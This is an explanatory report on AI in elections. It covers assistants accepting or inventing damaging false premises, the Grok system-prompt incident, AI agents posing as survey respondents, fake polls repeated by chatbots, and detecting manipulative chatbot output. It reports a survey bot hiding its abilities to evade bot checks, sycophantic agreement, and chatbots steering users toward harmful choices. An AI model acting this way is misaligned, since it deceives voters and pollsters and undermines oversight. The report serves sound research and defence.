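*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in December 2025. The researchers turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with sources.

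Models that reasoned step by step before answering still failed to challenge 26 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 42 percent (GPT-OSS 20B) of the false claims. With the strongest wording, the range was 37 to 70 percent. Reasoning helped a little overall, but it also made the models more decisive, including when they were wrong. Of 240 sampled replies that supported false claims, 43 percent used selective or misrepresented evidence.

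A user can't rely on a hesitant tone to warn her either. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, a study from July 2026, tested five models on real questions from Reddit, half of them with false premises. It reports that the models answered both kinds equally fluently, and that their confidence in their answers was little better than chance for telling the two apart.

Having the assistant check every premise before answering is an imperfect remedy, because it may also reject true premises. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested this with several models, including Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini caught at least 92 percent of the false premises, but it also rejected at least two-thirds of the true premises about cancer and between a quarter and a half of the true ones in a set of general facts.

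True premises are also much more common. Wang and colleagues classified 100 questions that people had really asked chatbots and found false premises in about 13. They therefore scored each method like this:

> overall score = 0.13 × score on false-premise questions + 0.87 × score on all other questions

By this measure, simply answering the question worked best. An assistant that corrected every false premise but disputed a fifth of the true ones would improve its answers to 13 questions in every 100 and spoil its answers to about 17. In an election, accepting a false premise and disputing a true one can both do harm, since an assistant that disputes a true scandal shields the candidate from it. If the assistant can't verify the lead report, it would do better to tell the voter so than to call the charge false.

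These studies measured what the models wrote, not whether users believed it. The models are also older than the leading assistants of late 2026, which may reject more false premises.

### A premise that the assistant adds

An assistant can also bring up the charge itself. Suppose a voter who has never heard of the report asks where Velden stands on water quality, and the assistant replies:

> Velden wants to replace the town's old pipes, although many residents lost trust in her after she withheld the lead report.

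The first half answers the question, but the second half includes a clause that seems to be about something else and presupposes that she withheld the report.

In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested biased answers in three experiments. The third, with 1,138 American voters, used a simulated voice assistant modeled on Amazon's Alexa. Participants read short neutral biographies of Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, who had run for prime minister of Australia in 2019, and said which they would vote for. Hardly any had heard of either man. They then chose questions from a list of ten, heard the answers and voted again.

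One question asked which candidate wanted a stronger relationship with the United States. Some participants heard that Morrison did, and that Shorten wanted to keep increasing trade with Russia and China. Others heard the same answer with the names reversed, so it can't have been accurate for everyone. The question hadn't mentioned Russia or China. The assistant added a damaging claim, as in the Velden example, but stated it openly.

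Epstein and colleagues measured influence by what they call vote manipulation power. This is the rise in the number of people choosing the favored candidate, as a percentage of the number who chose that candidate at the start:

> vote manipulation power = (votes afterward − votes before) ÷ votes before

A value of 43.8 percent therefore means that if 50 out of 100 people favored a candidate at first, about 72 would do so afterward. It doesn't mean that 43.8 percent of people changed their vote. In two of the groups in the table, the second answer favored the other candidate, to make the bias less obvious.

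| Answers heard | Vote manipulation power (percent) | Votes afterward, starting from 50 in 100 | Reported bias (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8 | 72 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 59.5 | 80 | 23.5 |
| 4, one for the other candidate | 59.2 | 80 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 83 | 40.7 |
| 6, one for the other candidate | 50.0 | 75 | 7.1 |

Among people who heard four answers for the same candidate, those who noticed the bias shifted much less than those who didn't (21.7 versus 75.0 percent). Noticing made little difference among people who heard six.

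These effects are far larger than those of real campaigns, but the experiment has the usual weaknesses of a laboratory study, such as participants with no party loyalty to guide them. Epstein and colleagues estimate that biased answers could shift millions of votes in an American national election, but that assumes people in a real campaign would react the same way, which Kalla and Broockman's field experiments give good reason to doubt. The laboratory experiment is a better guide to a race like Velden's, in which voters may know little about any of the candidates.

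That study can't show how often real assistants give biased answers, because the researchers wrote the answers themselves. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, came closer to answering this question by studying what models write when no one has asked them to persuade. They define spontaneous persuasion as the implicit use of persuasive techniques in everyday conversations that don't necessarily call for persuasion.

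Researchers took 40 requests for information or advice from Reddit and had a language model play the user in simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, then checked the replies, including its own, for 40 persuasion techniques. It found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4 percent of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts.

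The most common technique, in 68.9 percent of the replies, was an appeal to logic, so an assistant that gives a good reason for its advice would count as persuading. Poungpeth and colleagues counted techniques, not changes in belief, and they caution that a reply containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive. Framing, which appeared in 34.3 percent of replies, is closer to the Velden example because it means presenting a subject in a particular light. But a reply can frame a subject without presupposing anything false, and the study did not count unsupported premises.

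### A question at the end of the answer

Assistants often end a reply by asking what the user meant or offering to continue. After a neutral account of Velden's plans for the pipes, an assistant might add:

> Would you like to know what was in the report that Velden withheld?

Here the assistant asks the question, as in a push poll. The voter has even less reason to be suspicious, because the question sounds like an offer of help. If she says yes, or taps a button that sends the suggested question, the charge becomes part of her own request. The assistant may then build on it as it would on any other false premise from a user. Someone who read only her question and the next answer would think she had brought up the report.

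No published study appears to have counted how often assistants' closing questions contain unsupported premises, or tested how such questions affect users' beliefs. The leading questions that Frantzi and colleagues found were in debates about feminism, not in requests for information.

Search suggestions, the phrases that a search engine offers while someone types, are similar to an assistant's suggested questions. Epstein and colleagues cite research showing that search suggestions can shift opinions, and that negative words attract far more attention and clicks than neutral or positive ones. People would probably also tap a suggested question about a hidden report more often than one about pipe replacement. The experiment by Epstein and colleagues can't test this, because everyone chose from the same list of questions.

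### Four causes of the same sentence

Suppose an assistant really did write that residents lost trust in Velden after she withheld the report. The sentence could have at least four causes. A push poll is a deliberate attempt to persuade, and two of the four causes involve no such attempt.

The first is an accident of training. The model may have confused Velden with an official in another town, or learned from many news stories to associate mayors and lead reports with cover-ups. Training affects how models write about contested subjects. Poungpeth and colleagues found that the five models favored different techniques, which they attribute to differences in training. In Frantzi and colleagues' study, the AI with no assigned position still moved people toward one side.

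The second is agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. If the voter has written that she doesn't trust Velden, the assistant may supply a reason. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that models treat a strongly worded presupposition as a sign of the answer the user wants. David Rand, who studies persuasion by AI, similarly said that AI tends to mirror users' biases and describe candidates from the voter's own point of view. He was quoted in *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026), a New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer about voters who consult assistants.

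A third possibility is that the developer designed the model to favor one side, in which case the slant could appear in every product built on it. Developers do shape how assistants handle politics. Anthropic says it wants Claude to give balanced answers that let people reach their own conclusions. When Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, showed Claude her ballot and asked whom to vote for, it declined, as Anthropic had trained it to do. But when she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, Claude followed her stated preferences and recommended Karen Bass for mayor. Within a single conversation, it had moved from the caution its developer intended to agreeing with the user.

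Other developers could choose a less balanced design. Epstein and colleagues believe large technology companies already deliberately manipulate people's votes, but their experiments tested only answers the researchers had written.

The fourth cause is an operator's instruction. An operator could use the system prompt to tell the assistant to mention the lead report whenever someone asks about Velden. Even a general instruction can change how a model writes. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be as persuasive as possible, framing became 18.4 percentage points more common. The share of replies that encouraged users to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7 percent.

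When an assistant searches the web, someone outside the company can also influence its answer. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, campaign strategists have begun publishing material in formats that chatbots tend to draw on, such as bullet points, to get more favorable results. Velden's opponent could post a page about the supposed report and wait for assistants to find it. He would be planting the claim on purpose, even though neither the developer nor the operator had done anything to favor him.

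The best-known case of an instruction changing a public assistant's political output involved Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops and runs on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began inserting the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball pitcher's earnings. Some replies described the claim as disputed, but people who had asked about something else still saw it. The next day, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this broke its rules, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts.

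People noticed the change because the replies were so far off topic. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, each reply would have looked like an ordinary answer, perhaps a mistaken one. Some of Grok's replies mentioned instructions to discuss the subject, but a model's description of its instructions can be wrong. xAI, which had access to the prompt, confirmed the change.

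## Can AI that fills in surveys sway the public?

AI can answer survey questions as well as ask them. Suppose a newspaper in Nora Velden's town runs an online poll about the race for mayor, and her opponent's supporters have AI fill it in many times, each time posing as a different voter. The newspaper reports that Velden is behind, and some of her supporters give up on her. For this to work, the AI has to pass as a group of townspeople, readers have to believe the false result, and they have to change their votes because of it.

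### Can AI pass as a person taking a survey?

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that Westwood built to answer surveys as an invented person. It used a language model from OpenAI and kept track of its earlier answers to avoid contradicting itself. Westwood created 300 of these people, each with an age, income, education and other traits, and gave each one 20 questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. The program made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. It also hid its abilities, declining 97.7 percent of the time when given tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing computer code.

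A short instruction was enough to bias the answers. Without one, 38.3 percent of the invented people preferred the Republican in the 2028 presidential election. That share rose to 97.3 percent when Westwood told the program to favor Republicans and fell to 1 percent when he told it to favor Democrats. The invented people still reported about the same mix of party loyalties, so a pollster who checked only the balance of Democrats and Republicans would not have noticed the bias.

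However, Westwood mostly tested the answers themselves. To save time, he had the model produce them directly instead of entering them in an online form, though he showed that the program could also fill in the form. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an AI agent would also have to avoid detection on a survey platform that checks its members' identities and devices and tracks their behavior over time. Their objection is fair, although the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply and one of the five researchers works for Prolific, a survey platform.

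In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 tests for AI into a survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to AI agents, and to 893 respondents from seven online platforms. Five of the tests separated people from AI well, and the table shows how many respondents failed at least one of them.

| Who took the survey | Failed (percent) |
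|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4 |
| Prolific | 6.0 |
| Verasight | 8.6 |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8 |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8 |
| Clickworker | 14.3 |
| Qualtrics | 19.6 |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 41.0 |
| Commercial AI agents working alone | 100 |

Some of the respondents who failed were probably human, since people taking a survey at home may look up answers or paste in text. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes earlier research that traced apparent bots to people abroad who filled in surveys for money.

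The most effective test measured how respondents typed, which helps explain why Westwood's program did so well while the agents in the newer study did so badly. Westwood mostly checked what the program answered, and Zhang and colleagues also checked how the agents entered their answers.

One agent did escape detection, but its designer knew all the tests and could practice on the survey, and it didn't have to get past reCAPTCHA, a common check for bots. It took 22.5 minutes to finish, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody could make money this way, though someone who wants to change a poll's results doesn't need to.

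### What have survey companies done about it?

Survey companies disagree with Westwood about how serious the problem is. A month after he finished his draft, Verasight argued in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) that solutions already existed. Prolific developed a tool to detect AI-written answers and paid for a study that used it. The researchers flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 percent of 400 responses from a 13th, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. MTurk, which had the highest failure rate in the table, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

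Westwood wants companies to disclose how they verify their members and how many surveys each member takes. He also recommends recruiting people from lists of addresses or registered voters, because an AI agent can't easily get itself invited. He doesn't expect harder trick questions to work for long, and they could also screen out real people with less education.

### How many fake answers would change a poll?

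In a close race, a small number of fake answers can reverse the lead. If all of them favor the candidate who is behind, the calculation is simple:

> fake answers needed to erase a lead = real respondents × leader's margin

Suppose 600 real people answer the newspaper's poll, and Velden leads by 306 to 294, a margin of 2 points. Twelve fake answers for her opponent would produce a tie, and 13 would put the opponent ahead. Even at $6.23 each, 13 answers would cost only $81.

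Westwood did a similar calculation for seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have given the other candidate a lead larger than the margin of error.

The 13 fake answers would change the leader, but they would move Velden's margin by only about 2 points, which is well within the poll's sampling error. A careful reader would have considered the race too close to call either way. Fake answers do more harm when they push several polls in the same direction, because averaging the polls doesn't remove the bias. Westwood simulated ten polls of 1,500 people each and found that adding fewer than 30 fake answers to five of them could make a narrow lead look like a tie.

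The fake respondents would also have to get into the sample. This is easiest when anyone can join a survey, and Westwood thinks polls that choose telephone numbers or addresses at random are probably immune. The newspaper in Velden's town would therefore be at much greater risk if it posted a public link than if it invited people from the voter list.

People who use AI only to earn money from surveys could skew a poll without meaning to. Even when the AI had no political instruction, 56.3 percent of Westwood's invented people preferred the Democrat in 2028, an 18-point lead. If such answers made up 6 percent of a poll in a tied race, the poll would show the Democrat ahead by about 1 point. Other models might lean differently.

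No one appears to have documented a campaign using AI respondents to change a published election poll. Westwood's experiment and the newer tests show that it may be possible, at least on poorly protected platforms.

### How did a fake pollster get past the checks?

False polls can reach the public even when people check them. A firm called Wedgewood Polls appeared in June 2026 and released polls of some of the year's most closely watched races. The New York Times, the Silver Bulletin and other aggregators, which collect and average polls, included them. On October 20 Wedgewood admitted that it had invented almost all of its data, as Greenwood reported in *'It's Misinformation'* (2026). It said it wanted to test how easily a made-up polling firm could be taken seriously.

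The aggregators had questioned Wedgewood before it was caught faking data. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, say that their site, FiftyPlusOne, got two men's names from the firm, confirmed that one of them had worked in polling, and reviewed the firm's description of its methods. The New York Times also asked about its methods and funding. Wedgewood later confessed, on the same day that FiftyPlusOne asked for comment after investigating what the firm had sent it as raw survey data.

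Median Strategies, the company behind the fake polls of August 2026, had been less careful. It didn't say who ran it and ignored requests for information, so the main aggregators left its polls out, according to PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*. The usual checks therefore caught a crude fake but missed a better one for months. They would probably also miss a genuine poll with a few AI respondents, because the company, its methods and most of the answers would be real.

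AI services then repeated Wedgewood's numbers. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a project that put common voter questions about 63 midterm races to seven AI and search services. Between July 24 and October 20, the researchers collected 151,872 answers and found Wedgewood's numbers in 869 of them, or about 0.6 percent, across 15 races. Copilot accounted for 298, ChatGPT for 258 and Gemini for 13. None of the 869 answers cited Wedgewood's own website. Most cited aggregators, which made the numbers look more trustworthy.

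The AI services aren't solely to blame, since the aggregators hadn't spotted the fraud either. The data stop on the day of the confession, so we can't tell how quickly the services dropped the numbers. Because researchers asked the questions, we also don't know how many voters saw similar answers.

Wedgewood made up its results without questioning anyone, except in one Nebraska poll that it says was real, so it was not running a push poll. There is also no sign that it used AI respondents. The case shows only that a false poll can spread widely, whatever made it false.

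### Do published polls change votes?

Some voters join the side that seems to be winning, which researchers call the bandwagon effect. Others may rally to the underdog, or stay home because the result looks certain. A false poll could therefore hurt the candidate it was meant to help.

Experiments suggest that the bandwagon effect is real but usually modest. *The Bandwagon Effect in an Online Voting Experiment With Real Political Organizations* (Farjam, 2021) found that the leading options gained about 7 percent of the vote when participants saw poll results before voting. *Off the Fence, Onto the Bandwagon?* (Van der Meer, Hakhverdian and Aaldering, 2016) tested real poll results on a large sample of Dutch voters. The numbers alone had little effect, but voters moved toward a party when the accompanying text stressed that it was gaining support. The way newspapers describe a poll may therefore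 matter more than which party is ahead in it.

Real elections also provide evidence. Until a reform in 2005, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from mainland France had revealed the likely winner. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, estimated that knowing this lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner. But these voters knew that the election was practically over, while Velden's supporters would learn much less from a poll showing her 2 points behind two weeks before the vote.

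These studies also don't directly test how fake answers would affect voters. They mostly compare people who saw a poll with people who saw none, or polls with clearly different messages. A few AI respondents would only change a poll's margin by a point or two, and voters might see other polls too, so the effect on votes would probably be small. No published experiment appears to have measured it.

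False polls may do more damage through donors and reporters. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, was running in the Democratic primary for the US Senate when Wedgewood published a poll in late June that put her in single digits. She says her fundraising "dried up" and reporters began calling to ask whether she would quit. She left the race before the primary. Wedgewood's poll can't be the whole explanation, because other firms also showed her far behind, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Senate hopeful erupts after pollster admits faking data* (2026). But if a poll helps drive a candidate out, voters lose the chance to choose her, even if it changes no one's mind.

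Something similar happened on a larger scale in 2022, when many skewed polls made a Republican wave look likely. An investigation published in The Spokesman-Review reported that these polls had distorted the averages used by campaigns, donors and the press. The apparent momentum was not enough to produce a wave.

### When the respondents are openly artificial

Some researchers openly use simulated respondents. They ask a language model how people of a certain background would answer, hoping to predict public opinion more cheaply than with a survey. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared such predictions from GPT-4o-mini with a survey of about 60,000 Americans, using 84 policy questions and 20 groups, such as conservative white women.

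When the model repeatedly played a single member of a group, its answers were too much alike. When the researchers instead asked it to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each answer, its results were closer to the real responses in 77.3 percent of the 1,680 comparisons. These estimates are still predictions, and the model may miss a change of opinion that happened after its training.

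Under AAPOR's 2026 code, AI-generated responses do not come from research participants, and anyone who includes them in a study of public opinion must identify them. The code also treats words such as "poll" and "survey" as implying mainly human respondents. A simulated electorate deceives nobody as long as it is labeled as simulated. But if a website or an AI assistant repeated the numbers as an ordinary poll, readers would be misled much as they were by Wedgewood.

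The table compares these practices with a push poll.

| Practice | Who gives the answers | Who is deceived | Claim planted in a question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push poll | Real voters | The people questioned | Yes |
| Poll with hidden AI respondents | Real voters and AI | The pollster and the poll's readers | No |
| Invented poll | Nobody | Aggregators and readers | No |
| Labeled simulation | AI | Nobody, while the label remains | No |

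Hidden AI respondents and push polls both misuse the trust that people place in surveys. In a push poll, that trust can make voters less likely to doubt a caller's charge that Velden hid a report. AI respondents would mislead people who read the survey results about what other voters think of her. This might make her seem likely to lose, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to believe the charge.

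## Can one disguised persuasive question be recognized from its wording?

The newspaper in Nora Velden's town could look for fake respondents by checking how they typed, but a voter who gets a suspicious question from an AI interviewer usually has only the words to go on. So does a researcher who collects such conversations from outside the company that runs the system. Output-only detection means judging a system by the words it produces, without access to its instructions, training, internal workings or logs. Its simplest form is reading one question and deciding whether it is disguised persuasion.

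### Four checks on one question

Suppose a voter tells an AI interviewer that clean water matters most to her, and it asks:

> How has Velden's decision to withhold the lead report affected your trust in her?

A person or a program can start by identifying what the question presupposes, which here is that there was a lead report, that Velden decided to withhold it, and that this affected the voter's trust. If the question had begun with "if", the checker would look for the possibility it raised instead. This step needs the least judgment because the wording shows what the speaker assumes.

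The next step is to check whether the question's assumptions are true. Suppose the report came out two months late because the laboratory had to repeat its tests, and Velden had the first results the whole time. Her opponent would say she withheld the report, and she would say she waited for reliable figures. Town records can settle the dates, but people could still disagree about whether she "withheld" the report.

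Then the checker asks whether the claim damages or favors someone. Withholding a report about lead would hurt most candidates, although a voter who thinks unfinished results cause needless panic might respect Velden for it. The linguistic study *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025) similarly searched political speeches and AI imitations of them for presuppositions that carried attacks, praise or opinions, and called these "potentially manipulative". "Potentially" is sensible, since a loaded presupposition doesn't show that anyone meant to manipulate.

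The last check is whether the exchange needed the claim. The voter had mentioned water but not the report, so the interviewer could have asked what worried her about the water. If she had brought up the report herself, the question would have been a natural follow-up, though still a leading one. A firm running a message test has to mention the claim because that is what it is testing. So this check depends on the rest of the conversation and on why the operator is asking.

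A question that introduces a false and damaging claim for no good reason fails all four checks. That makes it a bad question, but it could still come from a careless model or a badly researched message test.

### How well can machines do the checks?

Researchers have tested machines on parts of this task, mostly using news articles and ordinary chatbot conversations rather than surveys. They often measure how well a machine's labels agree with people's using kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When people disagree with each other, it is hard to tell whether the machine is right.

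People agree well when the task is narrow. In Lachenmaier and colleagues' German study of loaded political questions, seven annotators judged whether a model's reply had accepted a false premise. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for the whole group and averaged 0.72 between pairs. But the researchers had based the false premises on the parties' published positions, so the annotators didn't have to decide what was true.

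Models have more trouble checking whether a premise is true, which explains why those that Wang and colleagues tested rejected so many true premises. They made this mistake even when given premises already extracted from the questions. Gemini 3 Flash rejected even more of the true premises about cancer when it reasoned first. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often reject what they can't verify. Few sources would cover a lead report in a small town, so a model might call the charge against Velden false even if it were true.

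Programs that detect propaganda techniques come closest to checking for damaging language. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) tested whether models could identify which of 14 techniques appeared in news articles. It used 536 articles in which trained annotators had marked 8,981 examples, with an average agreement of 0.6 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The best model, Gemini Flash 2.5, found 78 percent of the techniques, but only 54 percent of its reports were correct. When asked to explain its answers, GPT-4.1 found 95 percent, but only 37 percent of its reports were correct.

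The usual summary of these two figures is the F1 score, which is high only when both are high:

> F1 = 2 × (share of reports that are correct × share of cases found) ÷ (the sum of the two shares)

Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 0.64 overall. The best models scored 0.95 on loaded language, meaning words with strong emotional force, but this is also the most common technique in the collection, and a model that reported it in every article would probably score quite well. No model scored above 0.59 on "doubt", which is probably the technique most like an insinuating question. The older study *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) found that GPT-4 and two other language models were no better at detecting doubt than an earlier program trained for the purpose.

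Scores also depend heavily on how researchers define the task. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), the F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.82 when the detectors only had to classify whether a sentence contained a technique, instead of finding the exact phrase. The 0.82 is therefore not a general measure of how well machines recognize propaganda.

### Judging manipulative chatbots

Other tests use language models to judge what chatbots say. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests 14 models with 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behavior, such as favoring the developer's own products. Three of those models judged the replies, and three people also labeled 1,680 replies. None of the six categories covers leading questions. The nearest is probably "sneaking", in which a chatbot changes the meaning of a text it was supposed to rephrase.

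*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot that gave advice while secretly steering people toward a harmful goal. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority. Two of the researchers separately labeled 100 of its replies, and a language model tried to do the same. The table compares the two studies.

| What the judges looked for | Who is compared | Kappa |
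|---|---|---|
| Harmful content (*DarkBench*) | Models and people | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Sneaking (*DarkBench*) | Models and people | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| All six categories (*DarkBench*) | Models and people | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Hidden tactics and goals (Smith and colleagues) | Two people | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Hidden tactics and goals (Smith and colleagues) | A model and people | 0.01 to 0.11 |

The judges did well with dangerous advice, which is usually obvious from the text, but much worse when they had to infer the purpose of a reply. Smith and colleagues gave up on detecting tactics from the conversation alone and called it an open problem. For their main experiment, they had the manipulative chatbot choose a tactic before each reply and used that plan, which an outsider can't see, as the label.

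*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, a fifth of them about controversial public issues, and scored 15 manipulation strategies. The judges read each model's replies and also its private reasoning, which could reveal its intentions. Voters would see only the replies, so the scores don't measure how much a voter could detect.

A model's good score in one setting may also be a poor guide to its behavior in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated in six kinds of task, and the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.055 between tasks. A model that behaves well in a negotiation might still ask loaded questions in a survey.

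### Three hard cases

Better models would probably improve many of these scores, but some questions would remain difficult even for a perfect reader. One kind uses a true premise and leaves out the context:

> Does it worry you that the town published its lead report two months late under Nora Velden?

The question passes a fact-check because the report really was late, but it doesn't mention that the laboratory had to repeat its tests. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists such omissions among 38 techniques that can slant a model's political answers, and describes each technique as "individually defensible". To recognize this omission, a checker would have to know about the repeated tests and decide that a fair question should mention them. No question can include everything, so people will disagree about which omissions are misleading.

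A hypothetical question causes a different problem because it asserts nothing, so the "if" question about Velden hiding a report contains no claim to check. Walton (1996), in *Innuendo*, asked how anyone can detect a bad argument when its premises and conclusion are never clearly stated. A program could look for evidence that Velden hid a report, but honest surveys also often ask about things that haven't happened, such as a 10 percent rise in water rates. A platform could still forbid damaging hypotheticals that have no evidence behind them, and that might be fair, but breaking the rule wouldn't prove that the questioner was running a push poll.

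The hardest case is a message test with exactly the same wording as a push poll, like the two calls about Velden at the beginning. A detector that sees only the question must treat both calls alike:

> share of push-poll calls flagged = share of message-test calls flagged

A detector that reads only the text of a call flags push polls and message tests at about the same rate. If it catches every push-poll call, it also wrongly flags every message-test call. A more capable model can't solve this, because the difference between the calls isn't in the text.

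Facts about the calls would help much more than a closer reading. Suppose both campaigns ran in Velden's town, with 6,400 push-poll conversations and 600 message-test interviews. Someone who guessed that a randomly chosen recording came from the push poll would be right 91 percent of the time without listening to it.

A text detector could at least tell the voter that a question assumes a damaging claim the detector couldn't confirm. That would be useful whether the caller was a push poller or a pollster.

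### Why rare cases cause so many false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about most of the questions it flags if the base rate, the share of questions that really are disguised persuasion, is low. Collections of manipulative dialogue can hide this problem. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) offers 5,000 labeled dialogues from web videos and compares them with an older set of 4,000 from movies. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) introduced MultiManip, a balanced mix of manipulative and harmless conversations from reality shows. A detector that does well on a balanced set could still perform badly on real conversations, where disguised persuasion is probably much less common.

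Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations contain disguised persuasion, and their wording is enough to tell them apart from the rest. A detector with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity flags 95 percent of these conversations and correctly leaves 95 percent of the others unflagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised persuasion | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary conversations | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
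| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged conversations, or 1.9 percent, are real cases. The detector wrongly flags just one in 20 ordinary conversations, but there are so many of them that the false alarms far outnumber the real cases.

A second check and a narrower target can both help. In the table, the second check is as accurate as the first and is applied only to conversations the first one flagged. The narrower target is 2,000 conversations about the election, assumed to contain all 100 real cases.

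| Method | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9 |
| Second check with unrelated errors | 90 | 250 | 27 |
| Second check that repeats half of the false alarms | 90 | 2,498 | 3.5 |
| One stricter check (60 percent sensitivity, 99.9 percent specificity) | 60 | 100 | 38 |
| One check, election conversations only | 95 | 95 | 50 |
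| Second check with unrelated errors, election conversations only | 90 | 5 | 95 |

The second check works well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two similar language models might both flag any harsh question about a candidate, so the second would add little. People could do the second check, but at five minutes per conversation, 5,090 conversations would take about 424 hours. The disagreement between Smith and colleagues' two annotators also suggests that people would make plenty of mistakes.

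Looking only at election conversations removes most of the false alarms before the detector runs, but it would miss a push poll disguised as a survey about, say, local services.

Real cases could be even rarer than in this example. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. At that rate, less than 0.2 percent of the flags from a detector with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity would be correct.

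OpenAI's estimate comes from a language model that graded a sample of real replies. The grader must wrongly flag very few unbiased replies, because an error rate of even 1 percent on them would have produced an uncorrected estimate of about 1 percent. It may avoid these errors partly by missing subtle cases. Political bias also differs from planted claims, since it includes things like a chatbot giving its own opinion.

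### Do people notice?

People often don't notice when an AI is steering them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial or emotional decisions with a chatbot. Some chatbots had a hidden goal of pushing the user toward a harmful choice. Between 76 and 87 percent of people who talked with a manipulative chatbot found it helpful. In the financial conversations, 13 to 29 percent mentioned signs of hidden motives without being asked about them, compared with 8 to 10 percent in the emotional ones. More people might have reported suspicions if asked directly.

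Hidden assumptions in political messages may be especially easy to miss. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes research on Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly didn't challenge claims that the slogans implied, such as the claim that the left would open the borders, but pilot versions that stated the same claims openly met immediate resistance.

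Studies disagree about whether warnings help. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. Their views moved toward the AI's, and most didn't realize that it was biased or had influenced them. Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people before or after the task and "nothing helped".

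Warnings did work in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT persuaded people less when the researchers told them its training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Like Dodd and Bradshaw's note about the lawyer, this warning linked the text to an opponent, which gave people a clear reason to distrust it. The writing assistant may also have been harder to resist because people put its suggestions into their own essays.

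*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that a chatbot persuaded people less when the researchers told them it was trying to persuade them. About 79 percent of those who got this message remembered it afterward. In a group that saw no label, 29.5 percent said they had seen one identifying the chatbot as an AI. A voter could therefore misremember whether an AI interviewer said who it worked for, and a saved copy of the conversation would be better evidence than her memory.

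In Smith and colleagues' main experiment, which had 488 participants, those who saw more detailed warning labels explaining the chatbot's tactics and hidden goals moved 78 percent less toward its position than those who didn't. But these labels were based on the chatbot's own plans. A detector that often mislabeled harmless replies might lead people to ignore it or to distrust honest surveys.

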